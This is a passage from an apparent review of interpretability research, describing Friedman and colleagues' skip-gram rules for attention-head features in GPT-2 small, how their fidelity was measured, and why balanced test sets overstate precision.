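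These rules resemble those of the 1990s. An absence rule corresponds to "not x5", and a counting rule is similar to an m-of-n rule, although it can also compare two counts. The number of candidates is again a problem, because the number of possible feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of training examples.

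They reported that around 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. The rules worked best in the early layers. Features in higher layers needed more rules, which still matched them less closely. Each input corresponds directly to a token only in the first layer, so describing later features in terms of tokens requires chaining rules through the layers. These chains are incomplete because they omit the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

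To measure fidelity, Friedman and colleagues tested whether the rules predicted when a feature was active. They sampled 100 features from each head and collected activations on 50,000 text sequences. For each feature, they took the 100 passages where it was most active and 100 random passages where it was never active, and used half of these for evaluation. They reported precision (the share of predicted activations that are real), recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) and F1, which combines the two. If the rules never predicted an activation, they counted precision as 1.

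This test is easier than ordinary text because it leaves out passages where a feature is only slightly active. The feature is also active in half of the test passages, though it may be active much less often in ordinary text. Suppose a set of rules fires on 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. On a balanced test, its precision is 90/95, or about 95%. If the feature is active in only 1% of real passages, then among 10,000 passages the rules fire correctly on 90 and wrongly on 495, so precision falls to about 15%. Balanced scores are useful for comparing layers or ranking methods, but they don't show how often the rules would be right when they fire on ordinary text.

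Friedman and colleagues also tested absence rules on the model itself. For features in the first layer, they took passages that contained a skip-gram pattern and inserted one to four copies of a distractor at the beginning. The more copies they added, the less active the output feature became. Distractors appeared naturally in only 5–25% of passages with the pattern, so a tester who used only ordinary text could easily underestimate their importance. It is less clear how many features have such a rule, since the paper variously gives the share as over a fourth, over a third, and a majority.

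Unlike Trepan's trees, the rules therefore have some support as descriptions of the model's internal computation. But they cover much less of its behaviour, because each rule predicts only whether one feature inside one attention head is active, whereas a Trepan tree predicts the network's final answer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so at 100 features per head and 100 rules per feature, the sampled features alone would need about 1.4 million rules. Mistral Large 4 has roughly 8,500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.
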